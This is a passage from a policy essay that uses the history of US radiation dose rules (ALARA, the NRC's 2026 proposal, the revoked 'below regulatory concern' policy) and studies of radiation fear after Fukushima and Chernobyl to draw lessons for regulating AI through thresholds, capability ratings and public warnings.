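The NRC would also raise a separate constraint on radioactive releases from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC calculates, using LNT, that seventy years at the new level would add about 0.09 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, compared with about 0.04 at the old one. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied airborne releases from 412 facilities for an earlier rule, it found none that exceeded 0.01 rem. Facilities like those do not need the looser constraint, though a new type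 of plant might.

### The agency's reasons and its critics

The NRC complains that ALARA is vague and also argues that circumstances call for urgent action, citing global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" and the energy emergency that Trump has declared. McDermott likewise links Trump's nuclear plans to rising electricity demand from data centres.

Greater demand for electricity can increase what society loses when a precaution delays a reactor (C in the formula p × L > C), though the risk from each rem stays the same. That is a legitimate reason to reconsider ALARA if ALARA causes delays. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, did not expect major changes at existing plants, but he thought clearer rules could help companies designing smaller reactors move faster. The agency's estimated savings are modest, so most of the benefit would have to come from those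 companies.

Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that doses will rise without ALARA. McDermott reports that the NRC responds that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That response is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own proposal, which says that any threshold is probably no higher than a fifth of the yearly worker limit. The agency argues more convincingly that some risks are too small to be worth spending any money to remove. But that argument would also support the smaller change of keeping ALARA and using the $5,200 figure to define "reasonably". The NRC considered clarifying ALARA but rejected the idea because it doubted the effect would last.

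Critics also complained that they had too little time to respond. The public had 45 days to comment on what the NRC calls its first significant revision since 1991. More than 550 people joined a meeting in August, and NRC staff could not answer all their questions. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the agency refused to extend the deadline because an extension "would compromise our ability to deliver on the executive order". In a letter to Senator Patty Murray, Nieh (2026) called the 45 days sufficient.

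The timetable also affected the science. At the meeting, one participant asked why the NRC had not considered health risks other than cancer. Mike Franovich, who directs the agency's research office, replied that there was no peer-reviewed consensus model it could adopt "in this short time frame", and that the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements was not yet ready to recommend one.

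Trump's eighteen-month deadline fell on 23 November 2026. The NRC had finished some of the other rules he ordered, including one on licensing hearings that it published on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. But it appears not to have issued a final radiation rule by early December, which would leave ALARA in force for its licensees.

### Inertia, drift and a political decision

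The history of the dose limits fits inertia better than steady tightening. The NRC lowered the public limit in 1991 but twice refused to lower the worker limit, and it rejected the petitions to raise both limits. But one agency's decisions are a small sample. Countries that follow the international commission's advice adopted the stricter worker limit, so a regulator with different habits, or one that faced less resistance from industry, might well have tightened its limits more often.

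ALARA is better evidence for the critics of precaution, because it gave inspectors and licensees room to become more cautious without a formal decision. A government that wants to avoid this with AI should worry more about open-ended duties than about fixed limits. A requirement to reduce a model's risk "as far as reasonable" could become stricter in the same way, whereas making a specified test stricter would at least take a visible amendment.

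The president's order was the clearest change between the NRC's 2021 decision to reject the petitions and its 2026 decision to remove ALARA. The removal did not follow a discovery that small doses are safer than scientists had thought. In 2021 the NRC defended ALARA as a duty to take reasonable measures, though it had already heard complaints about excessive cost. In 2026 it wrote that this description was still correct but that the duty had worked badly in practice.

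That does not make the new decision illegitimate. How much to spend on avoiding a small risk is partly a value judgement, and the National Research Council's 1983 committee wanted public officials to make such judgements. Trump's order also had less effect on the scientific question, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept LNT for lack of a better model. But a relaxation that depends on one president's priorities may end under a president with different ones, and companies that take ten years to build a reactor need more stability.

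### What a working review would need

A better system would force a regulator to revisit a default even when no president demands it, for example by giving the default an expiry date. The NRC has put conditional expiry dates on some of its rules in response to another of Trump's orders. JD Supra's *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* explains that most of the agency's regulations fall outside that order because they belong to permitting systems that Congress authorised. The NRC also proposed an expiry date for its requirement that new reactors withstand an aircraft strike, but it withdrew that proposal after receiving significant objections and will deal with it separately.

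If a conservative default expires when the agency misses its review deadline, companies that dislike the default have a reason to delay the review. If it stays in force, its supporters have a reason to delay. An agency could reduce both problems by publishing a decision to keep, change or drop the default by a fixed date. If the decision is late, the default would stay in force for one short extension.

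The agency would also need to state in advance what evidence would change its mind, and scientists would have to be able to obtain it. Suppose the NRC promised to reconsider LNT if a study showed that the risk at a certain dose was less than half what LNT predicts. The formula used earlier for cancer studies implies that such a study would need about 400,000 people in each group at 100 mSv, which is difficult but conceivable. At 10 mSv it would need about 40 million, so the promise would be empty. At such low doses, the agency would have to accept evidence about biological mechanisms, as EPA did for chloroform under its guidelines. It should also say what findings would lead it to tighten the rules, such as better data on cataracts.

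AI developers could plan their evidence the same way. A laboratory trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, assuming the completion rate that Hong and colleagues found among novices without AI. That is about five times as many people as their trial had. A developer that rates a model dangerous because it "cannot rule out" a capability could commit to funding a trial of that size and state in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the rating or extend it to other models.

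Someone outside the agency or company should then judge whether the evidence meets the standard. For low-dose radiation, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements is an obvious candidate, but the NRC's timetable did not give the council time to finish its work. For reactor safety, the NRC has an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has been able to recommend that the agency start writing a rule and receive an answer within 90 days. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule that would end this power and the committee's regular reviews of the agency's safety research from February 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The agency could still ask the committee for a particular review, but the committee could no longer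 use the 90-day procedure to press for a rule the agency would rather not consider.

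## The failed attempt to declare some radiation risks negligible

Before the 2026 proposal, the NRC had already tried to tell licensees when they could stop reducing doses. In 1990 it adopted a negligible-risk level, a dose so small that the agency would no longer regulate the material responsible, which it called "below regulatory concern". Congress revoked the policy two years later.

### From the 1985 waste law to the 1990 policy

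The phrase "below regulatory concern" came from Congress. By the 1980s, federal law had made the states responsible for disposing of low-level radioactive waste, such as coveralls worn in nuclear plants, and the states needed new places to put it. The Low-Level Radioactive Waste Policy Amendments Act of 1985 set deadlines for them and required the NRC to consider petitions to exempt waste with so little radioactivity "as to be below regulatory concern". Exempt waste could go to an ordinary landfill.

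The NRC published its criteria for these petitions in 1986. Geer's 1991 law review note, *Below Regulatory Concern*, lists them. The waste could expose a member of the public to no more than a few millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem), and there had to be little chance that anyone would recycle it.

The second policy, which appeared in the Federal Register (1990) on 3 July, was much broader. Besides waste, it covered former nuclear sites, consumer products and the recycling of slightly contaminated equipment. The NRC set three dose criteria for each exempted practice:

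- An average of 10 millirem a year for the people most exposed.
- An average of 1 millirem a year for those people if the practice was widespread, as with consumer products. This figure was provisional.
- A total of 1,000 person-rem a year for everyone exposed.

A practice that met the criteria would need no further analysis of whether its doses could be lower. Regulators could still exempt practices that exceeded the criteria, case by case.

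The NRC used LNT to convert these doses into risks. At 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem, a dose of 10 millirem a year gives an annual risk of

0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

Over a 70-year life, this annual risk adds up to 3.5 in 10,000, which the NRC rounded to 4. The annual risk is five times the upper limit of Britain's "broadly acceptable" band, while the risk from 1 millirem a year falls inside that band. The total dose criterion of 1,000 person-rem a year corresponds to half a death a year. A practice would reach it by giving 10 millirem a year to 100,000 people or 1 millirem a year to a million.

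The NRC argued that people already accept differences in dose larger than these doses without noticing. Someone in Denver receives 60 to 70 millirem a year more from natural sources than someone in Washington, and a return flight across the country adds about 5 millirem. The agency did not claim that the doses were harmless, but it wanted to spend its staff time and its licensees' money on larger risks.

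One of the five commissioners, James Curtiss, supported the policy but thought the criterion for the total dose was ten times too high. The International Atomic Energy Agency had recommended 100 person-rem. Curtiss calculated that if the NRC exempted fifteen practices near its limit, it should expect 5 to 10 "excess health effects" a year. He found that unacceptable for risks the agency called too small to regulate.

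### What opponents said

State officials objected before the policy was published. The trade newsletter Inside N.R.C. reported in June 1990 that the NRC's director of state programmes, Carlton Kammerer, had sent the commissioners a long list of state and local measures against unlicensed disposal and told them to expect more. The commissioners approved the policy anyway. Maine, Minnesota, Iowa, Vermont and Pennsylvania passed laws to keep exempted waste out of ordinary landfills.

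Town governments joined in, including the selectmen of Lincoln, Massachusetts, who sent President Bush a motion calling for the repeal of the 1985 provision. They said it would permit "unregulated dumping" of a third of the nation's low-level waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) replied that this figure probably came from estimates that about 30 percent of nuclear plants' low-level waste, by volume, might qualify. The industry thought this waste contained only about 0.01 percent of the radioactivity. Both figures could be right, but a town worried about its landfill had reason to cite the volume, while an agency worried about cancer risk had reason to cite the radioactivity.

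In Congress, Representative George Miller held an investigative hearing and called the policy "senseless" and an "invitation for abuse by unscrupulous operators", who might hide more dangerous waste among the exempted waste. Senator George Mitchell of Maine said, "It should not be allowed to stand." Geer reports that the campaign group Public Citizen, 28 other groups and the state of Maine sued the NRC for not letting the public comment on the draft.

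Campaigners called the policy "linguistic detoxification", meaning that it made waste safe by renaming it. The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution's *"Below Regulatory Concern" Hoax* (1990) restated the NRC's own estimate of lifetime risk as "4 dead bodies in 10,000" and accused the agency of being willing to kill people "as long as it doesn't know who they are".

The Coalition went too far when it claimed no uncertainty about the four deaths. That figure is an average derived from LNT, and the true number could be zero if small doses are harmless. Even if LNT is right, the estimate assumes that all 10,000 people receive 10 millirem every year for life. About 2,000 of them would die of cancer even without this exposure.

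The Coalition's other arguments were better. The NRC had inferred from people staying in Denver that they accept the extra radiation there, but it had not asked whether they knew about it. Accepting one risk also does not oblige anyone to accept another of the same size. The Coalition also pointed out that the 1985 law allowed exemptions only where regulation was not needed to protect public health. It argued that if no dose is entirely safe, no waste can qualify. Congress probably did not intend that reading, since it would leave nothing to exempt, but the NRC had made the argument possible by denying that any dose was safe and then exempting some doses.

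The NRC held public meetings about the policy after adopting it. Tom Clements of Greenpeace Action (1990) complained that security guards at the Atlanta meeting had followed some members of the public and blocked others, and that nobody was allowed to hold up a sign. He wrote that freedom of expression "should be promoted rather than stifled by our government".

### Moratorium, revocation and withdrawal

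In February 1991 the NRC stopped acting on petitions to exempt waste and tried to negotiate a consensus. In July it suspended the whole 1990 policy. According to the National Academies' *Stakeholder Reactions and Involvement*, the agency insisted that every party with a major interest take part and put off lawsuits and lobbying during the talks. Four of the eight environmental and consumer groups active in the earlier meetings refused. Requiring every major party to take part meant that any one of them could end the talks by staying away. Putting off lawsuits and lobbying meant that opponents had to set aside their strongest means of pressure before they had won anything. The talks ended in December.

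The Energy Policy Act of 1992 revoked both the 1986 and 1990 statements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally withdrew them on 18 August 1993 in *NRC Withdraws Below Regulatory Concern Policy Statements* (1993). Opponents had defeated only a general rule for exemptions, because Congress left in place the NRC's older power to exempt materials from licensing, and the agency continued to use it case by case.

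Curtiss had warned Congress about this outcome. He thought that without a common standard the NRC would go on granting exemptions with less discipline and consistency.

### Four explanations for the failure

LNT gave opponents a simple way to turn a tiny risk into a number of deaths. If all 250 million Americans received 10 millirem a year, the model would predict

250,000,000 × 0.000005 = 1,250 deaths a year

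The policy would not have exempted such a practice automatically, because the total dose would be 2,500 times the NRC's criterion. But the NRC weakened this protection by letting applicants leave out anyone who received less than 0.1 millirem a year. If every American received 0.05 millirem a year, the total would be 12,500 person-rem, and LNT would predict about six deaths a year, but the official total under the NRC's method would be zero. The agency considered doses this small too uncertain to count. That is reasonable if LNT is doubtful at such doses, but the same doubt applies to many of the doses the agency did count.

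LNT cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone can do the same calculation for products that the NRC exempted without much protest. An NRC list from 1990 includes gas mantles and glazed tableware (exempt since 1947), luminous watches (1961) and smoke detectors (1969). People choose to buy smoke detectors, which may save their lives, whereas people who live near a landfill do not choose the radioactive waste in it and gain almost nothing from it.

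The NRC made this difference harder to address by refusing to consider whether an exempted practice had a net benefit for society, which it regarded as a value judgement for others to make. Curtiss disagreed, partly because the agency was already making an exception for products intended for children. He pointed out that it might reject a radioactive pacifier yet approve a product for the general public that exposed more children.

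The states, which had to find sites for low-level waste, objected for a different reason, which was that the NRC was claiming the power to decide which waste they could keep out of their landfills. In a letter opposing two bills that would have let states set stricter rules, NRC chairman Kenneth Carr warned of an "undesirable patchwork of regulations" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1990). Curtiss asked, in effect, why the NRC should "dictate how a State might otherwise wish to handle that waste stream" if the risk was too small to concern the agency.

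This dispute probably explains why the opposition reached Congress so quickly. Legislators who had no view on radiation biology could still defend their states' authority. The 1992 act also allowed states to regulate the disposal of any low-level waste that the NRC exempted in the future. That change alone would have met the states' complaint, but Congress revoked the policy as well.

The name "below regulatory concern" probably mattered little to the policy's failure, although it sounded dismissive and gave campaigners an easy target. A later NRC proposal with a blander name also failed. In 1999 the agency began considering general rules for releasing slightly radioactive solid material, a project it eventually called "Control of Disposition of Solid Materials". Several groups boycotted the meetings, and the agency received more than 900 letters. Steel and concrete companies joined the opposition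 because they feared that customers would avoid their products. WISE International (2005), an anti-nuclear network, reports that the commissioners rejected the proposed rule by five votes to none in June 2005, officially because other work was more urgent.

By then many groups distrusted the NRC, and the National Academies traced this partly to the events of 1990 and 1991. The policy also lacked determined supporters. The nuclear industry's trade organisation had been expected to petition for the exemption of some reactor waste, but a 1990 NRC staff plan said that this no longer seemed likely. Inside N.R.C. attributed companies' reluctance to fear of bad publicity. The companies that would save money were therefore unwilling to defend the policy in public, while its opponents were motivated to protect their local landfills.

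### Where a lower cut-off survived

Other cut-offs below which the NRC gives up control have lasted, and one of them allows a higher dose than the 1990 criteria.

| Lower cut-off | Level | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products such as smoke detectors | Set product by product | In use for decades |
| "Below regulatory concern" (1990) | 1 or 10 millirem a year | Revoked in 1992 |
| Release of former nuclear sites (1997) | 25 millirem a year, and as low as reasonably achievable | Adopted |
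| General release of solid materials (2005) | Set by a proposed general rule | Rejected by the commissioners |

Under the 1997 rule, the owner of a former nuclear site may release it for any use if the remaining radioactivity would give people no more than 25 millirem a year and the owner has made any further reduction that is reasonably achievable. The dose limit is two and a half times the 1990 criterion. The NRC had proposed 15 millirem after a series of workshops that the National Academies considered successful, but it then raised the limit and dropped a requirement for local advisory boards. The Environmental Protection Agency and ten campaign groups objected.

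The rule survived, probably because it makes owners clean up and does not declare any dose too small to reduce. The contamination also stays on a known site, whereas under the 1990 policy it could have gone to any landfill or into recycled metal. People near a closed plant can benefit from a clean-up standard, even one they consider too weak.

The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulate chemicals, treated a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million as insignificant in some of their rules. The NRC's 10 millirem a year implies a lifetime risk 350 times higher. A critique archived by the Federation of American Scientists used this comparison to argue that risks of no concern to the NRC were "of considerable concern" to other agencies. Part of the opposition may therefore have been to the 10 millirem level itself. A level of 0.1 millirem might have been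 easier to defend, though it would have exempted much less waste.

The European Union has put clearance levels into law, which are concentrations of radioactivity below which an operator may release material from control. They are based on international advice that the resulting doses are trivial. Their survival shows that a general cut-off for waste and scrap is politically possible, even among regulators who use LNT. It does not show which difference between Europe and the United States mattered most, since they also differ in how they divide power between levels of government and in how much the public trusts regulators.

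The NRC's 2026 proposal will be another test. Unlike the 1997 rule, it would let licensees stop looking for ways to reduce public doses once those doses were below 25 millirem a year, though licensees would remain under NRC control.

### Lower cut-offs in rules for AI

Rules that apply only to the largest AI models also set minimum thresholds. The European Union presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law passed in 2025 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶. Company frameworks have a similar effect, because a model below every capability threshold needs none of the safeguards tied to those thresholds.

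Nobody can repeat the LNT calculation for these models, because there is no figure for the risk per training operation and few people believe that risk is proportional to computing power. But opponents can do a similar sum for common crimes. They could cite Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $49.9 billion of harm a year from a model below the proposed hacking threshold. A cut-off designed to catch catastrophes would exempt that model, and defenders of the cut-off would have to explain who was dealing with the fraud.

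The objection to imposed risk partly applies to AI. Victims of AI-assisted fraud did not agree to the risk, but unlike the landfill's neighbours, many of them probably use AI and benefit from it. The name is less of a problem, because an AI rule usually defines which models it covers without implying that the others are safe, and exempting a smaller model doesn't require removing existing controls from it.

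The dispute over state authority could recur almost unchanged with AI. If Congress exempted AI models below some threshold and also barred states from regulating them, state legislators could ask, as Curtiss did, why the federal government needed exclusive control over a risk it had decided to ignore. Congress could avoid this by letting states regulate the exempted models, as it did for radioactive waste, but developers would then face the patchwork of state rules that Carr wanted to prevent.

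A regulator should also consider whether it can reverse an exemption. The NRC could have tightened its criteria later, but it would have struggled to recover waste already spread among ordinary landfills. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as risky, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can then add safeguards. But if the developer has published the model's weights, people will keep their copies. A cut-off for open-weight models therefore needs a larger safety margin.

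## Whether "no safe dose" makes people more afraid

The campaigners who turned the NRC's 1990 risk estimate into "dead bodies" used a figure the agency itself had calculated from LNT. Some critics of the radiation rules think this happens all the time. They say people have an exaggerated fear of radiation, or radiophobia, and that regulators make it worse by insisting that no dose is safe.

This complaint combines three claims: that people fear radiation more than its measured harm warrants, that the fear itself does harm, and that LNT or ALARA causes the fear. If the third is false, new rules would not make people calmer, even if the first two are true.

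### How psychologists measured the fear

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of people to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), members of a business club, and experts in risk assessment. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The business club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth.

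When Slovic's group asked the students and League members to estimate deaths in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list. They expected far more deaths in a disastrous year, but the prospect of disaster only partly explained the scores, because it plays a small role in most of the other 29 items.

The researchers also asked everyone to rate each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether the harm is delayed. All four groups gave similar answers, and nuclear power came at or near the worst end of every scale. The experts therefore agreed with the public about the qualities of nuclear risk, but their overall risk scores mostly followed the number of deaths a year.

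These ratings tend to rise and fall together. For example, people who call a hazard uncontrollable usually also call it catastrophic. Slovic used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines overlapping ratings into a few scores, and found two main ones. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed, and high on "unknown" if they see it as new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to do harm. Nuclear power was among the most dreaded hazards, while medical X-rays, which also expose people to ionizing radiation, scored much lower.

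Of all a hazard's qualities, dread best predicts how risky people think it is. But psychologists disagree about whether dread measures an emotion or mainly a judgement about how bad the consequences could be, which makes the first claim hard to settle. Someone who thinks risk means deaths per year will conclude that the students greatly overrated the risk of nuclear power. The Dutch nuclear regulator, which is especially strict about large accidents, might find their answers more reasonable.

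### Deaths after the Fukushima evacuation

The harm done by fear is easiest to study in Japan. An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave, and it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily.

By the end of 2025, Japan had recorded 3,810 "disaster-related" deaths, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026). This category excludes people killed by the earthquake or tsunami and covers those whose injuries or illnesses worsened under the strain of the disaster and of life as an evacuee. infoLibre's *Quince años después de Fukushima* (2026) lists 2,348 such deaths in Fukushima prefecture and 932 in neighbouring Miyagi. The tsunami itself, however, killed several times as many people in Miyagi as in Fukushima.

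The difference suggests that the nuclear evacuation killed many people, but the count comes from local committees. They certify these deaths after families apply, without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation, as a surgeon from the region explained at a *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*. Most of the dead had left because of an official order or a lack of services, so fear was at most one of the causes.

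Studies of nursing homes give firmer numbers. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) followed residents of five homes in Minamisoma. All five were outside the compulsory zone, but their managers evacuated everyone within two weeks, partly from fear of radiation and partly because food, fuel and medicines were running out. Of the 328 residents on the day of the earthquake, 75 died by the end of the study, a death rate 2.68 times the rate before the earthquake (95 percent interval 2.04 to 3.49). At the earlier rate about 28 would have died, so there were about 47 extra deaths.

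The death rate roughly quadrupled in two homes but did not rise in another, which had its own medical service, suitable vehicles and help from the government. Three homes moved their residents about 300 km without official support, to places that had only floor mattresses and no medical supplies for three days. Good preparation might therefore have saved many residents even if they had still been moved.

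Nomura and colleagues had no comparable homes that did not evacuate, so they could not separate the effect of moving from that of the disaster itself. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, compared three of the Minamisoma homes with two in the nearby city of Soma that did not evacuate. In the first 90 days, the death rate rose to about eight times its earlier level in the evacuated homes and about two and a half times in the others. The disaster clearly raised the death rate even without evacuation, and moving residents raised it much further.

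They then expressed both dangers as lost days of life for the 191 residents and 184 staff of the evacuated homes.

| What happens | Cause of the loss | Days of life lost, all people together |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried evacuation in March (what took place) | Evacuation, residents only | 11,000 |
| Evacuation 90 days later, after preparation | Extra radiation | 27 |
| No evacuation, 20 mSv in the first year | Radiation | 1,100 |
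| No evacuation, 100 mSv in the first year | Radiation | 5,800 |

The hurried evacuation shortened residents' lives by an average of about 58 days. If the loss of life from radiation continues to rise in proportion to dose, leaving in a hurry would have been worthwhile only if it spared everyone nearly 200 mSv. The managers could not know in March how much more radiation the damaged reactors would release, so their choice was more defensible at the time than it appears from the table.

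Murakami and colleagues found that evacuation was worse even when their cancer models assumed that every dose, however small, carries some risk. Someone who believed in LNT and compared the risks would have kept the residents where they were until better homes were ready, provided that food and medicine could reach them. LNT also did not dictate the first evacuation orders, which were based on distance from the plant rather than on a calculated dose.

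### Births and abortions after Chernobyl

After the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, some women in distant countries reportedly ended wanted pregnancies because they feared birth defects. The best-known claim is about Greece, where the average dose was below 1 mSv, and comes from *The victims of chernobyl in Greece* by Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues (1987). Greek women aborted an estimated 23 percent of early pregnancies, according to *Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe* by Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013).

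Researchers inferred that figure from a sharp fall in births in January 1987, rather than from hospital records. Many babies due that month were conceived before news of the accident had spread, so the fall suggests that pregnancies ended early. A fall in February or later could also mean that couples waited to conceive.

Many couples in Italy seem to have delayed conceiving. *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990) reports that births fell by 7.2 percent in February 1987 but rose by 4.8 percent between April and June. Over the first six months of the year, it counted 264,241 births, against 263,659 expected. Japan's Ministry of the Environment cites an estimate of 28 to 52 unnecessary abortions a day for five months, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in all. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the birth totals, because a shortfall of several thousand births should have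 been visible unless extra conceptions happened to offset it.

In Denmark, abortions increased most in the regions where radiation had risen most, though the doses were too low to cause a noticeable number of birth defects. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) concludes that public debate and anxiety "caused" more fetal deaths there than the accident did. The Japanese ministry describes the Danish rise as slight and lists no increase in Sweden, Norway or Hungary.

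*Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986 are not Attributable* (Melikhova, 2013) rejected the hypothesis that Chernobyl's psychological consequences changed the number of induced abortions that year. Melikhova compared abortions in 1985 and 1986 across 15 affected European countries and found significant increases only in Greece and Slovakia, both of which had legalised abortion in 1986. She found none in Soviet Ukraine or Belarus, or in the five most contaminated Soviet regions. These findings are strong evidence against the large totals in popular accounts, such as VICE's *why hundreds of thousands of women ended their pregnancies after chernobyl*.

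But yearly national figures can hide a short local rise like Denmark's. The legal change in Greece also explains a jump in recorded abortions better than it explains one month's sudden fall in births. Some women probably ended wanted pregnancies out of fear, perhaps a few thousand across Europe, though nobody has a reliable count.

### Experiments on precautionary messages

None of this shows that radiation rules cause the fear. To test that, researchers have to give similar people different messages, and they have done so mainly with messages about mobile phones. Phones and their masts emit electromagnetic fields too weak to strip electrons from molecules. Scientists have not established that these fields harm anyone at permitted levels, but some governments recommend precautions anyway.

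Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave 246 people, mostly students and staff at an Austrian university, a short text about the debate over "electrosmog". Everyone read that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. A quarter read nothing about precautions, while each of the others also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure "as low as possible", keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or the much stricter limits in Switzerland. Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

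People who read about any of the precautions felt more threatened on average than those who did not. The difference was statistically significant for the sensitive sites and the Swiss limits. For "as low as possible", the phrase closest to ALARA, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.074). The effect was small, since which of the four texts people read accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

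Half of the participants also read that some scientists thought it was very uncertain whether the limits were strict enough, but this had no detectable effect. If the result is right, hearing that the authorities are taking action alarms people more than hearing that experts are unsure, perhaps because they assume nobody would act without a reason. ALARA, which requires action below a limit that officials call adequate, would then be more likely to worry people than LNT, which is an assumption about cancer risk.

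In a second experiment with 84 people, some read that local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts should go. These people trusted the government's health protection less than the others did. They did not feel significantly more threatened. However, with about 42 people in each group, the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect below 0.6 standard deviations.

The main finding has held up fairly well. In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) reported a similar result from 639 people at two Swiss universities, and again found that precautions did not increase trust. According to a review in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, most later experiments produced similar results. In one of the exceptions, any brochure about electromagnetic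 fields raised concern, even if it covered only technical matters, so merely mentioning a hazard may be enough to worry people.

Greater concern need not do harm. In another experiment, researchers gave people precautionary advice and then pretended to expose them to a wireless antenna. The advice did not make them more anxious or cause them to report more symptoms. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* describes earlier work in which people rated the risk much higher when they assumed they took no precautions. Someone who reads the advice and follows it may therefore worry about phones in general without feeling in much danger.

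These experiments are only indirect evidence about nuclear radiation. Many participants had probably never thought much about phone masts, so one paragraph could change their minds, whereas most adults already have an opinion about nuclear power. Wiedemann and Schütz also didn't test the statement that no dose is safe. Their results make it plausible that precautionary rules add a little to the fear of radiation, but not that the rules created it.

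### Other sources of the fear

Many people first learned about radiation from the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later from weapons-test fallout. In Slovic's studies, nuclear weapons and nuclear power had the highest dread scores. Regulators adopted LNT during the same years, so the timing alone cannot show whether the weapons or LNT caused more fear. But photographs of a destroyed city probably frightened more people than an assumption about dose and cancer did.

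Secrecy gave people a reason to doubt official reassurance. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. A pregnant woman who later heard that her dose was harmless had to decide whether to believe officials, and a different dose-response model would not have helped her do that.

Accidents clearly frightened people too, but Slovic's group collected its first ratings before Three Mile Island, so that accident cannot explain why students put nuclear power at the top of the list.

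Lack of consent may explain why people accept some radiation and resist the rest. Patients agree to X-rays and expect to benefit from them, whereas neighbours of a reactor or a waste site often had no say. The EPA tells Americans that no level of radon gas is known to be safe and attributes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year to it, yet many householders never test their homes, perhaps because radon occurs naturally and nobody imposed it on them. This suggests that the words "no safe level" are not enough on their own to cause dread.

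Fear also differs between places with similar rules. Sweden and Norway received heavier fallout from Chernobyl than many other countries in western Europe and followed the same international radiation advice, but they had no reported rise in abortions. Japan apparently had no rise after Fukushima either, according to VICE, although births fell in some places. *Reduction in live births in Japan* cites a 10 percent average decline in Fukushima City over two years.

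*Evolving Public Awareness of Radiation in Post-Disaster Japan* (Takamura, 2026) reports an online survey of 5,257 adults in Japan in May 2024. Residents of Fukushima Prefecture, where the accident happened, knew more about radiation than people elsewhere in the country and saw less risk to health, which differs from earlier findings. Knowledge may have reassured them, but the most frightened residents may also have moved away. Either way, people living under the same national rules came to different views, and those views seem to have changed over time.

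Differences like these show that LNT alone is not enough to make people afraid. It could still increase fear where people already distrust the authorities, as it may have done in the dispute over the "below regulatory concern" policy.

### Warnings about AI

An AI catastrophe would have most of the qualities that Slovic's participants dreaded, since it would be involuntary, hard to control and possibly fatal to very large numbers of people. Critics worry that warnings about such a catastrophe frighten people unnecessarily and draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud.

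In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested both effects in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. So warnings do raise concern, much as news of precautions did in the phone experiments. Whether the added concern is excessive depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which no survey can measure.

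The experiments do not show what happens inside institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a legislature with time for only ten hearings on AI has to drop one on fraud if it adds one on catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites researchers who think influential policy agendas hide present harms in this way.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the evidence for that view, which rests partly on the claim that talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract money, someone would still have to show that the money reduced work on addressing present harms. Counting hearings, research grants and enforcement actions before and after prominent warnings would provide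 better evidence than either side has offered.

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor the researchers who studied phone masts tested how the public interprets a company's rating of its own model. OpenAI's "High" rating is easy to misunderstand because it describes what a model may be able to do, not how likely anyone is to be hurt. OpenAI can also assign it purely as a precaution, which even Altman's description of GPT-5.3-Codex obscured.

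If people react to AI ratings as Wiedemann and Schütz's participants reacted to precautions, announcing new safeguards will worry them, and adding a sentence about the lack of definitive evidence will do little to change that. But they might equally be reassured that the company is being careful. A researcher could test this by showing each person one of three versions of the same announcement, with no rating, with "High" alone, or with "High" and an explanation that the rating is precautionary. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions would take about 400 people per version, far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researcher should also ask how likely people think serious harm is, because some readers may become more worried simply because they understood the warning.

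## Whether rules for small diffuse harms suit catastrophic ones

Any deaths caused by low doses of radiation would occur one at a time, whereas the AI catastrophes that worry people most would kill many people at once. Rules that suit radiation may therefore not suit AI catastrophes.

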